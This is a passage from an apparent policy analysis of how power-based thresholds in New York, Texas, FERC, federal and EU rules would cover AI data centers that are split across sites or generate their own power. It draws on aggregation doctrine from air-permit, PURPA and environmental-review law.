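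Foley & Lardner, another law firm, points out that the legislature's bill would set the threshold at 20 MW, so a 49 MW project designed around the order could still be covered if the governor and the legislature settle on that figure. The bill exempts large data centers that start construction on or before its effective date, which gives such a developer a good reason to break ground quickly. But the exemption applies only to the pause on permits. The bill would also make utilities create a separate rate class for data centers of 20 MW or more and charge that class the full cost of serving it. A 49 MW site would seem to belong in that class regardless of when construction began.

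In the meantime, the developer has a site that can pass California's compute threshold in about six weeks.

### The legislature's 20 MW bill

New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), which passed on June 4 as S10642/A11560, would bar the DEC for one year from issuing any permit to a large data center. The bill is broader than the executive order, which covers only discretionary permits, but it still does not affect local approvals. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the bill sets the minimum for a data center at 1 MW of peak demand, applies some renewable-energy and labor obligations from 5 MW, and classifies a data center as "large" from 20 MW.

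The bill adds up facilities "under common ownership or control at the same site." Unlike the Sanders bill, it defines control, which it describes as the power to direct an entity's management and policies, directly or indirectly, through voting shares, a contract or other means. This would make it hard to divide a campus among shell companies that one firm manages. But the bill is weaker than the order on geography because it omits the word "contiguous." One owner's two 15 MW buildings on neighboring lots might count as one site or two, which would determine whether the owner has a large data center.

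Peak demand is also easier to keep below a threshold than the amount a site "can consume," which is the order's measure. Before a site opens, its peak demand is only the developer's forecast. An owner with equipment for 30 MW could plan to run it at 19 MW and argue that the site never reaches the threshold. The Sanders bill avoids this by counting rated capacity as an alternative to peak load.

A site must also receive electric, gas or water service from a utility or municipality, have applied for such service, or have caused a utility to incur an expense. A data center that burns utility gas in its own turbines would therefore still meet this requirement.

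The bill would require the DEC to publish a report within 18 months of enactment that includes the number, location, acreage, and average and peak load of the data centers now in the state. This would help people who study AI more than people who regulate it. New York would have a count of its sites between 20 and 100 MW, which almost no other place has. The report would not identify which sites do AI work, but it would give inspectors a list to start from.

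As of December 2, the bill was on its way to Hochul's desk (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026). Her decision is due this month. Her office has called the legislation complex and in need of further work, so she may well veto it, but she could also sign it and settle changes with the legislature afterward, as she did with the RAISE Act a year ago. The two New York definitions would combine easily, and a rule with contiguous sites, a real definition of control and a test of capacity would be better than what either measure has now.

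### Texas and the single site

Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 to keep its grid reliable and to stop ordinary customers from paying for power lines built for projects that never arrive. The act required the state's utility commission to write standards for connecting any customer whose total demand at a single site would exceed 75 MW, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. The threshold applies to the load that a customer asks to connect. A site that requests 74 MW is outside the standards, but with current chips it could perform about 3.7×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, close to what xAI used for Grok 3.

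A developer that crosses 75 MW takes on fairly light duties. These include study fees, financial commitments and disclosures, and a large load that connects from 2026 on must be able to cut its power use when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders it to in an emergency. Before adopting the rules, the commission dropped a non-refundable interconnection fee from its March proposal and extended the deadlines for bringing a project into service (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Given the cost estimates for split sites, no developer would build 14 sites instead of one to avoid duties like these, though some might still keep a project at 74 MW to get connected sooner.

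The act counts "the total load at a single site." ERCOT's planning rules also refer to facilities behind one or more "common" points of interconnection (where a customer's wires meet the grid) or service delivery. The word "common" could matter on a campus where each building has its own line from a different substation, because the owner could argue that the buildings share no connection point. I think this argument fails under the statute, which refers to the site and not to its wiring.

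SB 6 also contains the closest thing in American law to a duty to report sister sites. A large customer must tell its utility whether it is pursuing a similar request for electricity elsewhere in the state, but only if approval of that request would lead it to change or withdraw the current one. The rule is meant to identify developers who file in several places but intend to build in one. A developer who plans to build at every site and train a single model across them has nothing to report, because approval of one site doesn't make the others unnecessary. As introduced in the Texas Legislature, the bill extended the duty to requests "inside or outside this state." That version also told the commission to stop utilities from sharing what customers disclosed, which would protect trade secrets but keep anyone else from adding up the sites.

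In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in Texas's grid connection queue. He warned that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). The audit could show that one company is behind several modest requests, though it would not show whether the company plans to use the sites together.

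### Five conditions from FERC

In October 2025, the Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, to standardize how large loads connect to the grid. The department proposed a 20 MW threshold, which Clean Power Press (2026) describes as low enough to cover nearly every announced hyperscale AI campus. FERC chose a different threshold and a slower process. On June 18, 2026, it issued six orders to regional grid operators (Wilson and Li, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026). It did not adopt national terms, so each region has to justify or change its own (Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues, *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation*, 2026).

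The order to PJM, which runs the grid from Illinois to New Jersey, gives the suggested definition in full. PJM expects its peak load to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that. In FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), a large load has to meet five conditions:

- It is a new commercial or industrial customer.
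- It is "located at a single site behind one or more points of interconnection."
- Its peak load is 50 MW or more.
- It connects to the transmission system at more than 69 kilovolts.
- It is not part of a co-location arrangement, in which a load shares a generator's connection to the grid. FERC is dealing with those in a separate case.

FERC's wording on connection points is better than ERCOT's because it leaves out "common," so a campus with three separate lines still counts as one large load if it is a single site. The voltage condition is easier to get around. At exactly 69 kilovolts, a 50 MW load draws about 420 amperes, which an ordinary line can carry, so a developer could request that voltage where it is available and stay outside the definition at 50 MW or somewhat more. This isn't a loophole for FERC, which is concerned with the high-voltage network, but it would be one in an AI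 law that copied the whole definition.

The threshold is also provisional. Commenters had recommended values from 20 MW to 100 MW, and FERC told PJM that the right definition depends on the characteristics of PJM's system. PJM had 60 days to defend its existing terms or propose new ones, and could suggest its own definition. The order to New England's grid operator starts from the same "single site" wording, but each of the six regions could still end up with a different threshold.

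Another part of the PJM order bears on frontier AI, although FERC had only the grid in mind. The commission asked why large customers shouldn't have to disclose "any substantially similar pending transmission service requests" for the same load customer. As worded, this duty would be broader than the one in Texas because it doesn't depend on whether approval of one request would end another. It might cover two sister sites that a developer plans to link, but only if the customer has a load of at least 50 MW.

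FERC also asked about equipment to monitor loads that change too quickly for conventional instruments to record, such as the power swings of a synchronized training run, which a 15-minute meter misses. And it asked whether PJM should be able to disconnect large loads remotely in an emergency. If the regions adopt both ideas, grid operators will have better evidence of large-scale training than any AI regulator has, and they will be able to cut the power to it. They would have no authority to use the evidence or the disconnection for AI safety, and the smoothing techniques that Microsoft and others use would make the evidence less clear.

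The order also has a measure of closeness that doesn't depend on land. FERC treats a generator and a large load as "electrically proximate" if their combined effect on the grid is about the same as if they were at one substation, for example when they are no more than two substations apart. FERC applies this test only to a generator and a load, but a drafter could extend it to two loads. That would provide a fairly objective test for neighboring sites separated by a road or a strip of farmland. It would not cover distant campuses that work together, such as one in Wisconsin and one in Atlanta.

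### A threshold worth crossing

President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits uses a megawatt threshold to grant benefits rather than impose requirements. It offers faster federal environmental reviews and possible financial support to facilities that need more than 100 MW of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data generation. It is the only American rule compared here whose power test mentions AI.

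Crossing the federal threshold earns a benefit, so a developer planning 90 MW has a reason to add another 11 MW, and a developer with two neighboring 60 MW projects has a reason to present them as a single facility. In Texas, the second developer would prefer to describe two sites, each below 75 MW. Both descriptions might be defensible because the two rules use different words, but the federal application could be used as evidence against the developer in Texas. An AI regulator could look for such inconsistencies by asking developers for every application they have filed with any agency and comparing how many facilities each one describes.

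Attaching a benefit to the megawatt figure also makes it less reliable, because companies that want priority have a reason to overstate their load, just as companies facing a moratorium have a reason to understate it. A list of projects that qualified under the order would therefore be better evidence of who hopes to build at scale than of how much computing will exist.

### Europe's 500 kW reports

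The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators to report every year on data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. That much power can run about 390 H100s, which would need about two years of nonstop 16-bit training to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For this purpose, a data center is a structure or group of structures that houses and runs servers and related equipment. The definition doesn't limit the distance between structures, but operators report one location at a time.

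The threshold can be this low because operators only have to report information such as floor area, installed power, energy and water use, and waste heat. The public can see the resulting database only in aggregated form. A construction ban at 500 kW would be absurd because it would stop hospitals and universities from replacing their server rooms.

The directive also asks for each site's yearly incoming and outgoing data traffic, which no American rule in the table does. These figures could help identify linked sites. If two sites synchronously trained a model the size of Llama 3 for 100 days, with a gradient of 6.5 terabits and a training step every 26 seconds, each would report about 270 petabytes of traffic in each direction, provided operators count traffic on private fiber. A site with that much traffic and few public users would be worth asking about. But video services also move large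 amounts of data, and a developer who exchanged results every 30 steps would cut the total to about 9 petabytes, so traffic, like a power trace, is only a clue.

### Two linked sites in different counties

Suppose one company builds two 45 MW data centers 60 miles apart, in different counties, and joins them with its own fiber. Together they could perform about 4.5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, nearly as much as training Grok 4 used.

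Under New York's executive order, neither site reaches 50 MW, and the state can't add them together because of the land between them. If they shared a border, they would be contiguous and the state would have a 90 MW data center, even if that border were the county line. The legislature's bill would stop both for a year, but only because each is above 20 MW on its own, so it would not stop two 19 MW sites.

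In Texas, each 45 MW site would fall below 75 MW, so the large-load standards would not apply and the company would not have to disclose one site when it asked to connect the other. FERC's suggested definition would also exclude both. If the company enlarged the sites to 55 MW each, FERC's definition would cover them separately, and the disclosure FERC is considering might bring the pair to PJM's attention. The 45 MW sites would not benefit from the federal permitting order, but the 55 MW sites would total 110 MW, and the company might describe them as one facility to qualify. In Europe, the operator would report on both sites but would not have to link them.

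So where a rule covers the pair, it does so only because its threshold is low enough for each site to meet without aggregation. The same is true of the Sanders bill if a court reads "otherwise connected" narrowly. A lower threshold would cover more such pairs, but also more sites that train no frontier model.

Counting by site suits these rules because a new load can overload nearby substations and its fans can disturb nearby residents. Regulators enforcing an AI law need to know which sites work together. The simplest way to find out may be to adapt a disclosure Texas already requires, in which companies applying for power identify other requests that would replace the current one. They would instead identify other sites that will work on the same models, both when they apply and when a site's use changes, and would report this to an AI regulator as well as the utility. This would still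 miss a developer that rents from three landlords, because the landlords apply for the power and may not know which sites work together.

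## How permitting law treats projects split to stay under a limit

Companies were splitting projects to stay under legal limits long before anyone considered doing it with data centers. Air-pollution permits, guaranteed prices for small power plants and environmental reviews all depend on a project's size, and American regulators and courts have argued for more than forty years about when several installations count as one. Most of their tests combine sites that are close together.

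To see how much of this an AI law could borrow, suppose a company trains one model across two of its own 45 MW data centers, 1,000 km apart. Nvidia's trial between Chicago and Ashburn suggests it could do so with little loss.

### One source of air pollution

Under the Clean Air Act, large sources of air pollution need special permits, often once they could emit 100 tons of a pollutant in a year. Data centers come under these rules mainly through their backup diesel generators. *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025), from Virginia's environmental regulator, DEQ, gives a standard generator's emissions as about 18 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggests assuming that an emergency generator runs for 500 hours a year. At that rate, about 22 MW of standard diesel generators would reach 100 tons. An owner can stay under the limit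 with cleaner engines or a binding cap on running hours, or it can try to present one campus as two.

EPA counts several installations as one source if they pass three tests:

- They belong to the same industrial group, meaning that they share the first two digits of a government industry code.
- They stand on contiguous or adjacent properties.
- The same person controls them, or persons under common control do.

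If they fail any one of these, they are separate sources, however closely they work together.

EPA adopted the tests in 1980, after a court told it that a source should match the "common sense notion of a plant." *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019) recounts that EPA also considered a test for whether sites were functionally related, but decided that this would have "embroiled the agency in numerous, fine-grained analyses." Yet it soon began considering function when judging whether sites were "adjacent." In 1981 it decided that two General Motors operations a mile apart were adjacent because they shared a production line and a dedicated railroad connected them. For the next three decades, officials often gave weight to how much two sites depended on each other.

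The facts of the case that turned EPA against this approach closely resemble those of the two data centers. Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulfide from natural gas, about 100 wells that supplied it, and the underground pipelines between them. The wells were 500 feet to eight miles from the plant. The plant could emit just under 100 tons a year, so adding any one well would put it over the limit. EPA counted the plant and the wells as one source because they worked together to make one product. In *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA*, Judge Suhrheinrich (2012) wrote for a two-to-one majority of a federal appeals court that "adjacent" has only a physical meaning. The court sent the case back for EPA to decide whether the sites were close enough to be adjacent.

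Summit had not split its operations to escape the rules, since gas wells have to go where the gas is. The case also supports EPA's fear of fine-grained analysis. Summit asked for a ruling in January 2005. EPA twice replied that it couldn't tell, ruled against the company in September 2009, and lost in court in August 2012.

The judgment bears on the Sanders bill, which adds up "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected" sites. Summit's own pipelines did not make its wells adjacent to the plant, so a private fiber cable is unlikely to make two data centers adjacent. The bill would then add the two together only if they were "otherwise connected," a phrase the air rules don't contain.

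In a 2019 memo, Idsal, then acting head of EPA's air office, adopted the court's reading nationwide for every industry except oil and gas. Under that reading, properties that don't touch are adjacent only if they are neighbors, such as sites separated by a road. The memo set no fixed distance, and states that run their own permit programs may choose another reading. Oil and gas sites have a separate rule, which counts them together if they are within a quarter mile and share equipment. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, updated in October 2026, still refers developers to the memo. *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes these resources as a guide to, among other things, keeping nearby sites under common control from being counted together.

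Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, applies the memo by distance. Virginia DEQ generally treats one owner's facilities as separate if their property boundaries are at least a quarter mile apart, and as one if they are less than an eighth of a mile apart. It decides case by case in between. A developer can therefore plan the distance between facilities when buying the land.

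The control test has worked better against projects divided only on paper. One Virginia DEQ permit, for the Gainesville Crossing campus in Prince William County, covers generators belonging to five companies, GCDC Purchaser Phase 1 LLC through Phase 5 LLC, as a single new source. But EPA has narrowed this test too. It had sometimes found common control where one business merely depended on another. EPA (2018) instead asked whether one business could dictate the other's decisions that affect air-pollution compliance. The case involved a Pennsylvania landfill that planned to pipe its gas to an independent company next door for processing, and EPA concluded that Pennsylvania could treat the two as separate.

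That change would matter to a developer renting whole data centers from unrelated landlords. Under the older approach, a regulator could have argued that a landlord with a single customer was under that customer's influence, but the newer one would require the customer to have actual power over how the landlord runs the site.

### Projects built in phases

A company can also split a project over time. An existing plant needs a stricter permit if a change would raise its emissions significantly, so its owner has a reason to present one large expansion as several small ones. EPA combines such changes when they are "substantially related." It set out this test in January 2009, suspended it, and revived it in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018).

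Changes are substantially related if they depend on each other technically or economically. Building them at the same time isn't enough to make them count as one project. If more than three years separate two changes, EPA presumes they are unrelated, partly because companies plan and finance work in cycles. Evidence that the company planned a phased project from the start can overcome this presumption.

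In 2006, EPA had proposed writing these principles into its regulations, but it gave up because it couldn't find a clear dividing line. It published them as an interpretation instead, which leaves much of the judgment to the company that defines its project and the state official who reviews the definition.

Virginia has a firmer rule for its smaller permits, under which it may count construction phases within a five-year period together. The rule suits data centers because developers routinely build them in increments. The larger federal permits have no set period, and Virginia DEQ advises developers to stay below the major-source limit at every stage.

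### Wind farms a mile apart

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) created an incentive to keep power plants small by requiring utilities to buy electricity from renewable plants of up to 80 MW, at a price that reflects what the utility saves by not getting the power elsewhere. To measure a plant's size, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) adds up the capacity of equipment at the same site that uses the same energy source and belongs to the same owner or its affiliates.

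FERC used to treat equipment within one mile as one site and anything farther away as separate. According to Covington's *FERC Revises PURPA Rules* (2020), this rule kept developers from getting around the 80 MW limit by arbitrarily dividing a project. However, developers could still avoid the limit by placing equipment just over a mile apart. Stoel Rives' *Energy Law Alert* describes a landowner who challenged a developer's claim to have separate projects and asked for a hearing on the evidence. FERC refused in 2012 because it considered the one-mile rule a safe harbor that developers could rely on. Two affiliated 80 MW wind farms just over a mile apart could therefore both qualify, even if the same team had designed, financed and built them.

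In July 2020, FERC's Order 872 replaced the single line with three bands, which Taft's *Revision of PURPA Regulations in FERC Order 872 May Create New Regulatory* sets out:

| Distance between affiliated plants using the same energy source | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 mile | Always the same site |
| More than 1 mile, less than 10 | Presumed separate, but opponents may prove otherwise |
| 10 miles or more | Always separate sites |

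In the middle band, a utility or state regulator can point to characteristics the plants share. The factors in FERC's regulations include common control rooms, access roads and grid connections, shared financing, and construction or power contracts within twelve months of each other. These are good signs that somebody planned two plants as one project, and two data centers built to work together would have most of them.

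The presumption works because a utility that thinks it is overpaying has a reason to challenge it, and will look for evidence such as a shared control room. When an AI developer divides a training run, no one except perhaps a competitor has a similar reason to look, so an AI law would need a regulator that investigates on its own initiative.

### Idaho's answer

PURPA also entitles the smallest plants to sell at a price published in advance, and states can set the size limit. Idaho's limit for wind was an average of 10 MW over a month. A farm with 20 to 30 MW of turbines could meet it because the wind doesn't always blow. Projects over the limit had to negotiate a price, which took into account whether the power arrived when the utility needed it.

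*Idaho Power Company v. Idaho Public Utilities Commission* (Eismann, 2013), a judgment of the state's supreme court, describes how one developer responded to size limits. Wasatch Wind at first considered a 150 MW wind farm near the Idaho–Utah border. The two legal limits were 10 average megawatts and 80 MW, and in February 2010 it asked Idaho Power for a contract for either 10 average megawatts or something under 80 MW. In August it asked for two contracts, each for just under 10 average megawatts, and ten days later it set up a second company. Each farm ended up with 21 MW, and the utility asked for their exact locations to check that they were at least a mile apart.

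Idaho Public Utilities Commission's *Order No. 32298* (2011) concerns five more companies, Alpha, Bravo, Charlie, Delta and Echo Wind. Four planned 29.9 MW each and the fifth planned 27.6 MW, for a total of about 147 MW. Under their contracts, Idaho Power's customers would have paid more than $700 million over 20 years.

Idaho's utilities asked the commission in November 2010 to cut the size limit for the published price to 100 kW. On December 3 the commission declined to cut it immediately but warned that any change would apply from December 14. Five wind projects, Alpha through Echo, signed their contracts on December 13, and Idaho Power signed two days later. The commission rejected all five contracts because they were not signed by both parties before December 14. It rejected Wasatch Wind's contracts, signed later that month, for the same reason, and the state supreme court upheld that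 decision in 2013. In all, 17 wind projects lost the published price, according to North American Windpower's *Eligibility Cap For Wind Projects Stays At 100 kW*.

The lower limit applied only to wind and solar, the technologies that developers could easily divide. The commission called the limit temporary, but the Idaho Public Utilities Commission's *Order No. 34794* (2020) shows it was still in force a decade later.

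Idaho's cut in the limit to 100 kW was probably the most effective response to splitting in any of these fields, and it needed no aggregation rule. A 150 MW wind farm would have to become 1,500 separate projects to stay within the limit. But the cut also took the published price away from a farmer with a single 2 MW turbine who had never split anything. Idaho could accept this because larger projects kept the right to sell at a negotiated price. An AI law that banned construction above a limit would leave larger projects no such alternative. Cutting a 20 MW limit by the same factor of at least 100 would also lower it to 200 kW or less, so the law would cover ordinary server rooms.

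### Environmental reviews in pieces

Splitting a project can also weaken a government's review of its effects before approval, because separate reviews of its parts may each find nothing serious. New York's environmental rules call this segmentation, which means dividing a review so that parts of one project are treated as if they were independent activities. An agency may review a part alone only if it explains why and shows that doing so is no less protective of the environment.

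Guidance from the state's DEC gives officials eight things to check: whether the parts have a common purpose, reason for their timing, location, ownership and plan; whether they share impacts; whether they depend on each other functionally; and whether approving one commits the agency to approving others. Location is only one of the eight, so two distant sites could still be one project. This is the only test in this section that would explicitly let a regulator treat sites as one project because of the work they do together.

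The European Union requires an assessment of projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. Member states may set size thresholds for many kinds of project, and Ireland set one of 50 hectares for peat extraction. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999), the EU Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had wrongly relied on size without considering where projects were or how their effects added up. No peat project had needed an assessment, although industrial extraction was destroying bogs of conservation value. The Court added that splitting projects must not defeat the law's purpose.

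The Court applied the principle to deliberate splitting in *Ecologistas en Acción* (C-142/07, 2008). Madrid had divided the rebuilding of its urban ring road into more than a dozen projects. The Court left the Spanish judge to decide whether they should be treated together, considering in particular how close and how similar they were and how they interacted.

These judgments are more useful for identifying a bad threshold than for giving a developer a clear answer in advance. They require national authorities to consider combined effects, but the authorities still have to decide which projects to combine. In a 2009 case about a power line between Italy and Austria, the Court held that Austria had to consider the line's full length, although only a few kilometers were on Austrian land. Because the line was a single structure, the ruling may not extend to two separate data centers.

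### Building to just under the limit

Many developers respond to a threshold by keeping a single project just below it. In England, a solar farm of more than 50 MW used to need consent from a government minister instead of the local council. Developers designed so many at 49.9 MW that in 2024 the government acknowledged the limit was distorting the market. It first proposed raising the threshold to 150 MW, then settled on 100 MW, which took effect on December 31, 2025.

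The English limit applies to the AC power that a solar farm's inverters can deliver, not the combined rating of its panels. A 49.9 MW farm can therefore have considerably more than 49.9 MW of panels, which lets it produce more energy over the day without its output ever exceeding the limit. A law based on a data center's peak load would similarly let its owner use more energy over the day without raising that peak.

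Raising the threshold removed the reason to stop at 49.9 MW without requiring anyone to decide whether two neighboring solar farms were really one, though projects may now cluster at 99.9 MW. This was sensible because the limit mainly determined who would review a project. If a safety law raised its limit whenever developers kept projects just below it, it would exempt projects it was meant to cover.

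California has applied a similar pair of limits to data centers. The state's Energy Commission licenses power plants that burn fuel and can generate 50 MW or more. It may exempt plants of up to 100 MW if they would cause no substantial harm to the environment or to energy supplies. The commission treats all the backup diesel generators at a data center as one power plant, so large data centers in Santa Clara and San Jose have had to apply for exemptions. Several of these applications were for 96 to 99 MW.

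The generators at such a site can total well over 100 MW because some are spares. The commission counts the building's maximum load instead, since the generators supply only that building and can't send power to the grid. Its approach shows that a regulator can count dozens of machines together without much trouble when they all serve one building, but it doesn't combine two buildings in different cities.

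### The two data centers under each test

The table applies each test to the two commonly owned 45 MW data centers, 1,000 km apart, that train one model.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, single source | Separate | Same industry and same owner, but the land isn't nearby |
| Clean Air Act, related projects | Separate | The sites depend on each other technically, but the test combines changes at one source |
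| PURPA's site rule | Separate | Ten miles is the limit, and the sites are about 620 miles apart |
| New York, segmentation | Could join two sites in the state | No two places in New York are 1,000 km apart, so one site would be outside it |
| EU, project splitting | Probably separate | The sites interact, but their local effects don't overlap |
| English solar threshold | Separate | It applies to each generating station |
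| California, backup generators | Separate | It applies to each data center |

New York comes closest to treating split sites as one project. If the sites were in Buffalo and on Long Island, a reviewing agency could find that they share a purpose, plan and owner and are functionally dependent on each other. The agency would then have to review them together, but they still wouldn't be one 90 MW data center under Executive Order 62, which counts only contiguous land.

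Distance makes sense in most of these laws because the harms are local. People near two generators a few hundred yards apart breathe smoke from both, which wouldn't happen if the generators were 1,000 km apart. PURPA is different, because overpaying for wind power costs customers the same however far apart the turbines are. Congress wrote the limit in terms of a "site," and distance gave FERC a simple way to define one. Idaho's experience shows that distance is a weak test for common planning, because a developer can pass it by placing projects far enough apart.

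AI safety laws are meant to prevent harm from trained models. The distance between sites is the wrong thing to measure, because a model can do the same things whether it was trained in one building or two.

### Wording that would join them

Congress could cover the test case by adding "including sites that work together to train an AI model" after "otherwise connected sites" in the Sanders bill. The bill's ownership test would remain, so the two commonly owned data centers would count as one site, but three that a developer rents from unrelated companies would not.

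To cover both, a drafter would have to replace the tests of location and ownership with one about the training run:

> Facilities count as one facility, wherever they are and whoever owns them, if a developer, or several acting together, use them or plan to use them within the same twelve months to train the same model.

The ownership wording deals with rented sites. The planning wording lets the definition apply before training starts, but it raises the same problem of proving intent as California's SB 53 does. The definition needs the twelve-month limit because megawatts measure a rate. Without the limit, a regulator would add up the power of sites used for a model years apart, even though the developer never used that power at the same time. EPA's three-year presumption for related projects serves a similar purpose.

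The definition of "train" would need to include generating training data. Otherwise a developer could keep one site below the limit and have others produce the millions of answers that reinforcement learning requires. Setting a minimum contribution for a site to count, such as 1 percent of the run's computation, would exempt a laboratory that ran a few tests. A developer would have to split the run across more than 100 sites to exempt all of it.

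The main objection to a test of function is that, as EPA said in 1980, it leads to endless argument about particular facts. Summit's seven-year dispute shows that the risk is real. But EPA had to decide how much a plant and its wells must depend on each other, and there was no natural place to draw the line. Whether a building's chips worked on a particular model is a narrower question, and a regulator should usually be able to answer it from the developer's own records. This is also easier than measuring training compute, because the regulator needs only a yes or no for each site and can ignore number formats and discarded runs.

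A regulator outside the company still can't see those records. A presumption like the one in PURPA's middle band could get around this by putting the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. The law could presume that all the large sites a frontier developer owns or rents work together unless the developer shows from its records that some do not. A presumption that depended on fast links between the sites would be weaker, since low-communication training can run over connections that many data centers already have.

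A construction ban that used the definition would have the same timing problem as the Sanders bill's use test, because a company could build two sites for other customers and later start training across them. Virginia DEQ warns developers that it may have to reconsider whether sites are adjacent if their ownership or boundaries change, and an AI regulator would need the same power when a site's use changed. Even after the sites were built, it could then require the company to register the pair and admit inspectors.

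## Data centers that generate their own power

Adding up the power use of several sites helps only if regulators know how much each one uses. The utility usually has that figure, which is a large part of the case for power thresholds. But a utility's meter records only the electricity a site buys, and more and more AI data centers generate some or all of their own, mostly from natural gas.

### Four ways to power a site

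Nearly every data center has backup generators, usually diesel, which start when the grid fails. In normal operation the site buys all its electricity, so the utility has a complete record of its use.

Other sites have a grid connection but also run gas turbines or engines on their own side of the meter. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the research firm Cleanview, reports that the developer Crusoe finished 360 MW of turbines at the Stargate campus in Abilene in January 2026. The turbines let large training runs start before the full grid connection was ready. The meter at such a site shows total power use minus on-site generation.

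Co-location connects a data center to a power plant that also supplies the grid. Under FERC's definition, quoted in Troutman Energy Report, the data center connects on the generator's side of the point where the plant joins the transmission system. Electricity can then reach the chips without crossing the grid.

An islanded site has no grid connection. Joule Capital Partners plans an islanded campus in Utah that would run on its own gas engines and reach 12 GW by 2032.

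A site's connection to the grid can also change over time. Meta's data center in El Paso will run on 813 small gas generators, 366 MW in total, with no grid connection for its first five years. After that, the local utility will probably ask to connect the generators to its network.

### Why developers build their own plants

Data centers generate their own power mainly because grid connections take too long. In northern Virginia a new data center can wait seven years for a connection, Thomas reports, and the utility AEP Ohio signed no new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year, so a 100 MW site loses $1 billion to $1.2 billion in revenue for each year of delay. To avoid that loss, developers will accept inefficient generators, including reconditioned engines from Boeing 747s.

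On-site power suits training because a developer can restart an interrupted run from the last saved copy of the model if a turbine fails, whereas customers notice at once when a chatbot goes down. Off-grid sites are therefore somewhat more likely than others to be used for training, and training sites are the ones an AI regulator most wants to find.

Fast construction also shortens the early notice a power threshold can give. GE Vernova says it can install one of its trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days, and xAI's first Memphis data center went from site work to running chips in about four months.

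Estimates of planned capacity vary widely:

- Thomas counts 59 American projects with about 90 GW of planned on-site generation, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country.
- Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives a worldwide figure of 114 GW of on-site gas across 115 projects, as of March.
- Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reports a count by the non-profit Global Energy Monitor of 189 GW of gas generation planned at American data centers by the middle of the year.

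Thomas and BloombergNEF both found only about 2 GW in operation, and xAI's two Memphis-area sites account for 1.5 GW of Thomas's total. Thomas expects around 3 GW by the end of 2026. He told Axios that perhaps 20 to 25 percent of all proposed American gas plants will ever operate. At that rate, 38 to 47 GW of the 189 GW would operate, which is still about as much as all the world's AI data centers use today.

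### Which triggers still work

A compute threshold applies however the developer powers the chips. Whether a power threshold applies to a data center that generates its own power depends on whether the rule counts all of the site's power or only the power it requests from the grid.

Suppose a developer wants to build a 200 MW data center. The table shows how each rule would treat it under the four arrangements, assuming the site is where that rule applies. In the second column, the site generates 160 MW and the developer requests 40 MW from the grid.

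| Rule | Backup generators only | 160 MW on site, 40 MW from the grid | Attached to a power plant | No grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill, 20 MW | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New York Executive Order 62, 50 MW | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New York legislature's bill, 20 MW | Covered | Covered | Covered if it uses utility power, gas or water | Covered if it uses utility gas or water |
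| Texas SB 6, 75 MW | Covered | Open to dispute | Separate approval if the plant already exists | Not covered |
| FERC's suggested definition, 50 MW | Covered | Unclear | Excluded, but FERC's co-location orders apply | Not covered |
| Federal permitting order, 100 MW | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies | Probably qualifies |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive, 500 kW | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

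The Sanders bill and New York's order cover every version of self-generation because their thresholds are based on how much power a site can use, not how much it buys. In New York, generating power may even put the developer at a disadvantage, because a large gas plant would normally need one of the state permits that the order pauses, while a site that buys its electricity might not.

Texas's SB 6 is less clear. It counts "the total load at a single site," which suggests 200 MW, but the developer would argue that only the 40 MW it requested matters. A drafter could settle this by defining load as all the power the site uses, whatever its source. The law still wouldn't cover an islanded site, because the duties begin with a request to connect.

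Even where a rule covers an islanded site, regulators still have to find out how big it is. The Energy Department could demand building plans under the Sanders bill, but it would have no meter readings to check them against.

### FERC's orders for PJM

FERC regulates interstate transmission, so it has jurisdiction over an on-site power plant only where the plant or its customer uses the grid. In December 2025 it found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable because they were unclear about what service co-located data centers needed or what they had to pay. It largely upheld that decision on June 18, 2026.

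Part of the dispute concerns netting, which means subtracting the load that on-site generators serve before calculating transmission charges. Take a data center that uses 300 MW and generates 300 MW behind its meter. Under the old rules it could net the whole amount and pay nothing for transmission. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) explains that FERC has now approved a limit of 50 MW at any one location. The data center would therefore pay for 250 MW, unless it chose one of three new services for customers who agree to limit what they draw:

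- An interim service, which PJM can interrupt until it finishes the grid upgrades that full service requires.
- A firm service up to a fixed number of megawatts.
- A non-firm service that PJM can cut before its firm customers. A customer may reserve any amount, including 0 MW.

PJM wanted to apply the 50 MW limit to the combined rating of the generators. FERC rejected this and applied the limit to the load. Using the load also suits an AI regulator, because spare generators inflate the combined rating.

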